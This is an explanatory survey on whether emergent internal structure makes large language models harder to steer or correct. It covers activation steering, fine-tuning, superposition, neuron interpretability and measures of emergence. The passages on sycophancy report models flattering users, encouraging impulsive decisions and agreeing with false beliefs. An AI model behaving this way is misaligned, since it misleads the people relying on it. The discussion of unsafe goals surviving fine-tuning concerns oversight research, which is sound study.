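# Does emergent internal structure make large language models harder to control?

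## What controllability and emergent structure mean

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Their developers choose the architecture, the training data and the training procedure, but do not specify all the internal organisation that arises in training. The unspecified organisation is called *emergent structure*. Examples include components with specialised jobs, directions in the models' internal activations that represent concepts, and patterns of behaviour stable enough to resemble a character. Whether emergent structure makes a model harder to steer or correct is an open question, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "emergent" and "control".

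### How a transformer works

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another (from a name to a later pronoun, say), and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

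vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

This running total is called the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an information highway that runs from input to output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that because the total is a sum, researchers can split a computation into the contributions of single components. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

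*Weights* are the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes using those weights while it processes a particular text. They include the residual stream.

During *pre-training*, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. *Fine-tuning* trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning of ChatGPT's models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the developer's system rates the model's answers and adjusts the weights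 to make higher-rated answers more likely.

Induction heads are the standard example of structure that nobody designed. When a model processes the sequence A B C A B, two attention heads together raise the probability of C, because C followed A B earlier. Barez and colleagues report that in the models Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same window.

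### Three levers

Anyone who wants to change a finished model's behaviour can alter the prompt, the activations or the weights. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey from control engineering, divides the field along the same lines.

Prompting is the easiest way to control a model. Developers mostly use a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The usual way to change activations is *activation steering*. A researcher records activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that lack it, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a *steering vector*, v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To change the weights, a developer fine-tunes the model or edits chosen weights directly.

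OpenAI used two of the levers in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's account, the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, but only the return to the old weights removed the problem at its source.

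Activation steering tends to be weaker than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest in *Steer Like the LLM* that this is because a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that fine-tuning and activation steering can both be written in the same mathematical form, as updates to the network's linear layers. Results about one may therefore apply to the other, but this can't be assumed.

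### Four meanings of "harder to control"

A model is *controllable*, in the strict sense, if some intervention of a given kind can bring it to the desired outputs from any starting point. Control theory has formal versions of this definition. *Steerability* is how far, and how predictably, a given intervention shifts the model's behaviour in the intended direction. For example, if a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less, its steerability is how much, and how predictably, a given intervention reduces the flattery.

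*Resistance* means that an intervention of normal strength has less effect than the developer intended. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, but even under the best configuration, the three best-performing models still gave in to the user in 24.3, 25.1 and 25.3 per cent of test cases. These results don't establish that the models' internal structure caused the resistance. Heyman and Vandeputte's result suggests that steering vectors are imprecise tools, and a floor shared by three different models could just as well come from the test questions.

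*Fragility* means that the intervention damages abilities it was not meant to affect. For example, the chatbot flatters less but also gets worse at arithmetic. A real example comes from training in the opposite direction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Four kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 percentage points, though its mathematics scores held steady.

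The same experiment is a much better illustration of *spill-over*, where an intervention meant for one behaviour changes others too. The training data changed only the tone of the answers and kept their content, but the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief. So a developer who asks for warmth gets flattery as well. Ibrahim and colleagues take the extra errors for a change in behaviour, because scores on general benchmarks mostly held and the models refused harmful requests as often as before. That seems the better reading, though the errors could also count as fragility, since accuracy is an ability. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature*.

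*Reversion* happens when later training weakens or undoes a change that earlier training made. For example, a developer trains flattery out of a model, trains the model on something else some months later, and the flattery returns. The GPT-4o episode is similar, though it may not be a case of reversion. OpenAI made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI describes each update as new post-training, so the flattery may have come from a different mix of ingredients in a fresh run rather than from undoing an earlier correction.

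These four failures can occur separately. For example, a network that changes easily under any intervention would show no resistance, but its corrections might not last because it changes so easily. A study that measures one of the failures therefore provides little evidence about the other three.

### What "emergent" means

Much of the writing on language models uses "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly. This use follows Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 applied the word to abilities that large models have and small ones lack. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can be an artefact of scoring. A test that accepts only a correct sum gives no credit for two right digits out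 of three, so steady progress looks like a jump. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported cases but not all, because later work also found abrupt changes in smooth measures and in internal representations within single training runs.

How suddenly an ability appears mostly doesn't matter for the question of control. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word "emergence" for successful performance together with new *coarse-grained* representations inside the network that account for it. A coarse-grained description replaces many small variables with a few large ones that still predict what happens. In fluid dynamics, their main example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its total mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change. They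 list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: reorganisation with growing scale, rapid transitions, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on another.

Few claims about language models fully meet that standard. The closest case in their review is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But they note that a later analysis found something closer to a collection of separate heuristics, and that the evidence that the representation drove the model's predictions was weak.

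An ability can also appear suddenly even though the structure behind it developed gradually. In *grokking*, which occurs in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, performance on new examples stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. Measurements of the networks' internals show that the mechanism responsible grows gradually throughout the plateau. A jump in a score is therefore poor evidence that a network's structure has just changed.

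Emergent structure here means organisation that training produced and nobody specified. This is a looser notion than Krakauer and colleagues' emergence, because it includes induction heads whether or not they amount to a coarse-grained theory of anything. Interest in emergent structure as a subject of its own is fairly recent. *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues, 2022) found too little research on how functional units, parts of a network that group related functions, form. Researchers have since introduced more numerical measures.

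A related term, *self-organisation*, means that ordered patterns form through many local interactions, without a plan for the whole. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, following the physicist Hermann Haken's description of systems that become organised without direct guidance from outside. The term fits only partly, because although nobody plans a network's internal structure, the training algorithm adjusts every weight towards a goal that the developers set. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, where simple parts such as molecules generate complex order, from "knowledge-in" systems, which take their order from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems, which is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from physics to them.

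### Obstacle or handle

Jacob Steinhardt's *Complex systems are hard to control* draws on the study of complex systems to make the clearest argument that emergent structure is an obstacle to control. Structure that arises without central control offers no obvious place to intervene. It also tends to be redundant, much as traffic can move to another street when one is closed. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so changing one copy may have little effect. Feedback between the parts can make the whole system resist a change or respond disproportionately. Steinhardt concludes that developers should not expect fine-tuning to fix a base model that pre-training left with unsafe goals.

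Much of the argument's appeal comes from social examples. AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* describes how Argentina, around 1900, taxed bachelors but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down. Bachelors began paying women to confirm a refusal. Nobody organised the scheme, and it would have continued if any one participant had left.

Neurons, however, have no interests that would make them respond to an intervention as bachelors respond to a tax. Steinhardt raises this objection in the post and answers that groups of neurons might come to act as adaptive units, and that users and markets form feedback loops around the model. He also concedes that resistance to change was "not yet commonplace" in deep networks. A model's weights are fixed while it runs, so the network cannot adapt to a steering vector over weeks as drivers adapt to a new road. Later layers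 can at most compensate within the same computation, and lasting adaptation needs further training. The analogy therefore fits reversion better than resistance.

Some versions of the argument are circular. In *The Agentic Regulator*, a paper on financial regulation, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) classify generative AI as a complex system and claim that complex systems inherently lack controllability. If a system counts as complex partly because it is hard to control, calling it complex doesn't explain why it is hard to control. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post raises much the same objection.

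The opposite view is that internal organisation makes control feasible. Krakauer and colleagues write that emergence brings an "enormous cost saving in how systems are described, predicted, and controlled". Engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without following every household. High-level descriptions provide "levers for control and design"; without them, anyone who wanted to influence the world would have to work on its smallest parts. Similarly, a language model without internal organisation could be controlled only through its billions of separate weights. If the model is organised, a single direction may control a whole behaviour. In some models, for example, adding or removing one direction strongly changes how often they refuse requests.

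This argument also has a gap, because a compact description of a model does not necessarily give researchers a usable way to control it. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm that it causes a behaviour, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably.

The two views can both be true. If a model represents warmth and agreement along overlapping directions, a developer can easily change both together but will find it hard to change one alone. The same structure would then lower resistance and increase spill-over.

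### What a good test needs

To answer the question for any of the four meanings, a researcher would have to vary the amount or kind of structure while holding other factors fixed, especially the model's size, training length and general ability. These three tend to increase with structure, and each could affect control by itself. A larger model has more room for redundant copies. Longer training may make a behaviour harder to change, regardless of how the network organises it. A more able model follows instructions better, so it will look easier to control by prompt.

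Most studies compare finished models that differ in several of these respects at once. For example, *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) steered internal features that respond to being addressed by someone. This raised or lowered sycophancy consistently in instruction-tuned models, but had inconsistent effects in their base versions. The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning made the features useful for control, because the tuned models had also had more training and were more sycophantic before steering. A model that starts out more sycophantic will seem more steerable because it has more sycophancy to lose. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, the initial rate of sycophancy correlated with the reduction from steering at r = 0.75.

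Ibrahim and colleagues made a tighter comparison. They fine-tuned two of their models again on the same conversations with the same settings, but towards a cold style, and reliability held steady or improved in most conditions. This points to warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, as the cause of the drop in reliability. However, their experiment varied the intervention, not the structure inside the model.

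For structure, the closest design is the *forked run*. Researchers take one checkpoint, a saved state of a half-trained model, and continue training from it several times, changing a single factor each time, so the resulting models match in size and training length. Changing only the random seed may not help much, since Barez and colleagues report that representations mostly come out alike across seeds. Researchers can instead interfere with the structure directly. When Angelica Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention patterns that track syntax in a language model, the grammatical ability that normally follows them developed late. This is good evidence that the structure matters, but it also shows the main obstacle to a clean test, which is that removing the structure removes some of the ability too.

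## How internal structure is described and measured

Researchers need to measure a model's structure before they can vary how much of it there is. Some treat the model as a network of connected parts and borrow measures from neuroscience and statistical physics. Others examine how the model represents concepts and how distinct those representations are. Few have checked whether their measurements predict how a model responds to an intervention, so most of this work describes a possible cause of control problems without showing that it is one.

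### Distances between neurons

Neuron-based multifractal analysis scores how far a model's network has organised itself during training. Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, start from two signs of self-organisation in nature: interactions between the parts become more varied, and the whole becomes more orderly. They look for both signs in the model's weights alone, so calculating the score requires no text or test questions.

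They first give every connection a length, which is 1 divided by the size of its weight. A weight of 0.5 gives a length of 2 and a weight of 0.01 gives a length of 100, so strongly connected neurons lie close together. The sign drops out, which means that a connection that excites the next neuron counts the same as one that suppresses it. The distance between two neurons is the length of the shortest route, with a penalty for routes that have many connections:

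distance = smallest value, over all routes, of (sum of the connection lengths + k⁵), where k is the number of connections in the route

The penalty is 1 for a direct connection, 32 for a route of two and 243 for a route of three.

Next they draw a "box" around each neuron, let its radius r grow, and count the neurons N(r) inside. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet. In general, N(r) grows roughly as r^D, where D is the *fractal dimension* and need not be a whole number.

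Neurons differ in how their neighbourhoods fill up, so a single D can't describe the whole network. For each neuron i, Xiao and colleagues take p_i(r), the share of its neighbours that lie within radius r. They raise it to a power q and add up the results for all neurons:

Z_q(r) = sum over all neurons of p_i(r)^q

Neurons with many close neighbours account for more of the sum as q increases, and dominate it when q is large. For each q, the sum grows as a power of the radius, with exponent τ(q). These exponents give α(q) = dτ/dq, the local dimension that contributes most to the sum at that q, and f(α) = qα − τ(q), which indicates how common that dimension is. Plotting f against α gives the *multifractal spectrum*. If every neuron had the same dimension D, then τ(q) would equal qD, α would equal D at every q, and the spectrum would be a single point.

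They read two numbers off the spectrum. The *irregularity*, α_0, is the position of the peak, and a lower value means a more orderly network. The *width*, w, is the distance between the largest and smallest α, and a higher value means that the neurons' neighbourhoods differ more. The degree of emergence at training step t combines them:

E = (w(t) / w(0)) × log(α_0(0) / α_0(t))

In an invented example, w grows from 1.0 to 1.5 during training while α_0 falls from 2.0 to 1.6, so E = 1.5 × log(1.25), or about 0.33. Because the width w only multiplies the logarithm, E is zero if α_0 doesn't change, however much the spectrum widens. If α_0 rises, E is negative.

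Xiao and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved many checkpoints from each training run. The spectrum widened during training at every size. In models with more than about 100 million weights, α_0 fell until roughly step 35,000, about a quarter of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and then settled. (Xiao and colleagues call the steps "epochs".) In the 14-million model, α_0 rose slightly. The spectrum's width settled near the same step only in models above a billion weights, and kept rising in those up to 410 million.

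E also rose along with the models' accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Both E and accuracy rose quickly until about step 15,000 and more slowly until about step 40,000. At step 512, E was low in all the models, but by step 53,000 it was higher in larger models and grew with the logarithm of model size.

The correlation is weak evidence that E measures anything important. Accuracy rises during training and with model size, so almost any quantity that also rises will correlate with it. Xiao and colleagues left out the 14-million- and 31-million-parameter models because they did not show self-organisation, but these were the models most likely to depart from the correlation. On two other benchmarks, WSC and LogiQA, accuracy fluctuated while E did not. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were of limited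 use, but the results fit equally well with E tracking some abilities and not others.

Xiao and colleagues averaged over ten random samples, each with only 64 neurons per layer, while layers in the larger models have thousands. They report that sampling leaves the estimated dimensions unchanged, but a search for the shortest route through 64 neurons per layer leaves out nearly all the routes in the full network. Distances based on weights can also change while the model behaves exactly as before, for example if an engineer doubles the weights that feed an attention head's output matrix and halves the output matrix.

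Xiao and colleagues did not measure controllability. A follow-up would be fairly easy, because anyone can download Pythia's checkpoints, build a steering vector for the same behaviour at each one, and test whether the vector's effect changes with E. The result would still be hard to interpret without a way to separate E from general ability.

### A connectome for a language model

A *connectome* is a map of the connections in a brain. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin built a similar map for two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B. They mapped the outputs of *transcoders* rather than neurons. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using many units, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoders gave them 16,384 units per layer. They ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and linked units that tended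 to be active together.

Both models had four properties that neuroscientists find in the cortex. A short chain of links connected almost any two units (a "small world"). The units formed communities, with many links inside each and few between them. A few hubs had far more links than the other units. The pattern of joint activity differed from the pattern of the underlying connections. The values Deng and Jin found were close to those of the cortex. The hubs and communities corresponded to recognisable features of text, such as syntax or meaning.

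Co-activation reflects what a model does with real text more closely than weights do, but some of the structure it shows may come from the text itself. Words cluster by topic, and a few occur almost everywhere, so units that each tracked a single word would also show communities and hubs. Running the same procedure on a model with random weights would help identify structure that the model did not learn, because any structure found there must come from the text, the architecture or the method.

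The choice of units matters less than it first appears to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which includes Gemma 3 models, reports that many transcoder units closely match single neurons in the original network. The choice of links between units still matters. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds graphs of attention heads and finds that the graphs are more integrated when a model combines information and more modular when it passes information along unchanged. It treats these graphs only as supporting evidence, because their properties depend on how one constructs and draws them.

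A group of units is more relevant to control if changing it changes the model's behaviour. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested groups from a co-activation graph of Gemma 2 2B by using them to steer the model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, which is evidence of compact mechanisms for those prompts but not for the rest.

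### Spectra

Researchers can also summarise a weight matrix by its *spectrum*, a list of numbers showing how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In a large matrix of random numbers, these values fall within a predictable band. Training pushes some of them far outside it, and the steepness of the resulting tail of the distribution gives one number per layer. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed this measure into a way to judge a trained network's quality without test data. The method takes little computation, but it can't be used to tell what any of the stretched directions stand for, which a developer would need to know to use them.

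In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) similarly fitted the correlations between neurons' activations, in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Within about ten training steps, the neurons became widely correlated. By the end of training, at about step 200,000, the correlated group had become smaller and more compact. The fitted exponent rose and fell repeatedly during training, so a single value is a poor guide to how far training has gone.

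Liu and Wang's trained networks also had a few highly connected hubs. Networks with such hubs are usually robust to random damage but vulnerable to damage at the hubs, and Liu and Wang expect the same of neural networks. If this held for language models, the harm done by an intervention would depend on which part of the network it changed. However, the early surge in correlation faded in their larger networks, which were still tiny compared with language models, so there is little reason to assume that their other findings hold at larger scales.

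### Concepts as directions

Most work on controlling models from the inside relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. According to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, the important property is that representations add and scale, and a concept could occupy several dimensions and still be linear in this sense.

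A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the directions may overlap slightly, it has room for far more, roughly exp(C × n) according to the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, where C depends on how much overlap is allowed. *Superposition* is the idea that models use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

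A related idea is *polysemanticity*, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemanticity with superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so they are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the concepts are at right angles and don't outnumber the layer's dimensions. A developer could therefore change one concept without affecting the other.

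Overlap is what makes a push along one direction move others. Let v and u be directions of length 1 that stand for two concepts. The amount of u in an activation vector h is the dot product u·h. After steering with strength α along v, it becomes

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the directions. The unintended shift is the strength of the push times the cosine.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for the residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A push of strength 10 along one concept's direction therefore moves an unrelated concept by about 0.16. Related concepts can overlap far more. If the directions for warmth and agreement had a cosine of 0.5 (an invented figure), the same push towards warmth would move agreement by 5.

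Small shifts may still matter if there are enough of them. If a model represents 16,384 concepts in random directions, the unintended shifts, added as the square root of the sum of their squares, come to about twice the size of the push. The later layers determine whether this does damage. A small shift won't affect a neuron that becomes active only above some threshold, but a large push can carry many neurons past their thresholds at once.

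A developer can remove the overlap with a known concept by subtracting from v the part that points along u. The cleaned vector no longer moves agreement, but it has less effect on warmth. If the cosine between v and u is 0.5, it keeps three-quarters of the effect. If the cosine is 0.9, it keeps only 19 per cent, and the developer must add a vector about 2.3 times as long as before to get the original shift in warmth. In this simple picture, spill-over and resistance both come from the overlap. The developer can either accept unwanted changes in agreement or add a longer vector to get the same change in warmth, which may damage something else.

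### Fractured and entangled representations

Overlap is more worrying if training also splits a concept into several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often does this. A model might, for example, have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. Under their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis, the pieces also become entangled with unrelated ones, so the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to spaghetti code, with the same logic copied into many files in slightly different forms.

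The hypothesis predicts two of the four failures of control. Fracture should produce resistance through redundant copies, the mechanism Steinhardt describes, and entanglement should produce spill-over. But Steinhardt treats redundancy as a normal property of complex systems, while Kumar and colleagues consider it a defect that better training could avoid.

Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from very small networks that each produce one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it on every pixel shows everything the network can do, and a researcher can draw the activations of each internal neuron as an image in the same way. On the website Picbreeder, users evolved networks that drew skulls and butterflies, choosing which pictures to "breed" over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce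 the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the neurons of the evolved networks showed simple, symmetrical patterns that matched the parts of the picture, while those of the trained networks showed irregular patterns that did not.

They also varied individual weights and observed how the picture changed. The evolved networks were much better at producing meaningful variations. This test comes closer to measuring control than most structural comparisons in the field, and it favours the view that the kind of structure matters more than the amount. The comparison is flawed, though, because Picbreeder's users chose which pictures to breed from and may have been selecting networks that vary well. The ease of control might come from that selection rather than from the tidy representation.

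Kumar and colleagues describe the picture networks as an analogy for language models, but nobody can draw a language model's entire behaviour as an image. There is also no agreed numerical measure of how fractured a network is, and Kumar and colleagues judged the patterns largely by eye. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research mostly describes representations and seldom evaluates them, because it assumes that a network with good predictions must have learned good representations.

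Sheppard and colleagues propose measuring the quality of a representation indirectly, by how easily it can be compressed, because a good representation should be regular and regular patterns are easy to compress. They train a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network learns to do its task while keeping its activations easy for the UFO to compress. Networks trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly showed visibly more regular patterns. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task that produces grokking. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding a UFO cut the number of steps needed to solve new problems more than tenfold with weight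 decay and more than a hundredfold without it.

The method is useful for studying control mainly because it changes a network's structure while leaving its output almost the same. A researcher could train two networks for the same task, one with a UFO and one without, and then see which is easier to correct. This would come close to isolating the effect of structure, which most comparisons of finished models cannot do. The method would first have to work on language models.

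### How much a single neuron carries

Until recently, most researchers would have agreed with Kumar and colleagues that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, but only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), however, found superposition mainly in the early layers, while some later neurons represented a single higher-level property, such as whether a text is Python code. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into latents that are often easier to interpret than neurons.

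Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in October 2026 in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that expanded from one meaning into neighbouring ones during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

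The essay also revisits the examples that had convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated things together. One was a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detected a V shape found in both. Among the sceptics in the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings are understood.

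Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to ignore. Later technical work is more precise. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts for every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's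 computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look at a neuron's input or its output. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, examined these output vectors using the J-lens, which shows what concepts a model represents partway through its layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

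In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic in the sense that unrelated texts activate it, but its output does one simple thing. Switching off a neuron with a simple output can still have side effects if the model uses it in many contexts. A developer who switched this one off to make the model worse at naming password-cracking tools might also make it worse at naming the authors of the Gospels.

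Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable in a model's neurons but hard to edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output worked about as well as trained methods, which suggests that this readability has some practical use.

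In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. With the same limit on the rise in prediction error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. A developer may therefore have many more neurons to check or change in a larger model, even if each neuron is just as readable.

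The clean-neuron findings and the superposition hypothesis may both be right, because they can apply to different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, because it has to carry information from many layers in a limited number of dimensions. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference noise. If Linsefors is right, clean neurons do not remove the interference problem for activation steering, since most steering vectors act on the residual stream.

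### What the measures have in common

All these methods reduce a large set of numbers to a smaller description, and all depend on an early choice of unit. Xiao and colleagues chose connections between neurons, Deng and Jin chose transcoder units that are active together, and Shone and Dunlap chose the vectors that neurons add. None of these is obviously right, and results for one unit don't apply to another. Xiao and colleagues call a network regular when the typical fractal dimension of its neurons' neighbourhoods is low, while Sheppard and colleagues use the word for a network whose activations are easy to compress. No one has shown that networks that are regular in one sense tend to be regular in the other.

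The measures also imply different standards for good structure. Deng and Jin say hubs and communities make a model resemble a brain, while Kumar and colleagues would ask whether a community is a single reusable mechanism or one of several copies. A co-activation graph can't show which it is, because two copies that serve different contexts are rarely active together. They may appear in separate communities and look like healthy specialisation.

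More generally, correlations between units can miss how the units combine. Suppose two units are each on half the time, independently of each other, and an outcome occurs when exactly one of them is on. A co-activation graph would not link the units, because they are uncorrelated. Yet the outcome depends entirely on the two together, and the state of one unit gives no information about it without the state of the other.

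Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to test for exactly this kind of joint effect before they call anything emergent. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

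Information is redundant if it is available from either source alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. In the two-unit example, each unit carries 0 bits about the outcome and the pair carries 1 bit, so that bit is synergistic. If the units were perfect copies of each other and of the outcome, the bit would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

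They describe three tests. The first looks for synergy between pairs of parts when predicting those parts' future states. The second checks whether a large-scale variable, such as a group's average, predicts the system's future in a way that its individual parts do not. The third is a practical shortcut. It takes the information that the large-scale variable carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about it:

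Ψ = I(V now; V later) − sum over all parts of I(part now; V later)

A positive Ψ indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. Suppose that ten parts are all copies of one unchanging bit, and V is that bit. V and each of the parts carry 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. In a network with many redundant copies, subtracting the same information repeatedly can hide real synergy elsewhere. Trained language models may well be such networks, in which case the shortcut would be least reliable where Steinhardt's argument would apply.

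By this standard, neither E nor the connectome's communities are evidence of emergence, since neither measures synergy. Induction heads and concept directions would also have to pass the test to qualify. The standard is much stricter than the meaning of emergent structure used here, and it is hard to apply. The number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. Researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy to suit their data from several, some of which are built on incompatible requirements. With two sources there are three equations for four unknowns, so the amount of synergy calculated depends on the definition chosen.

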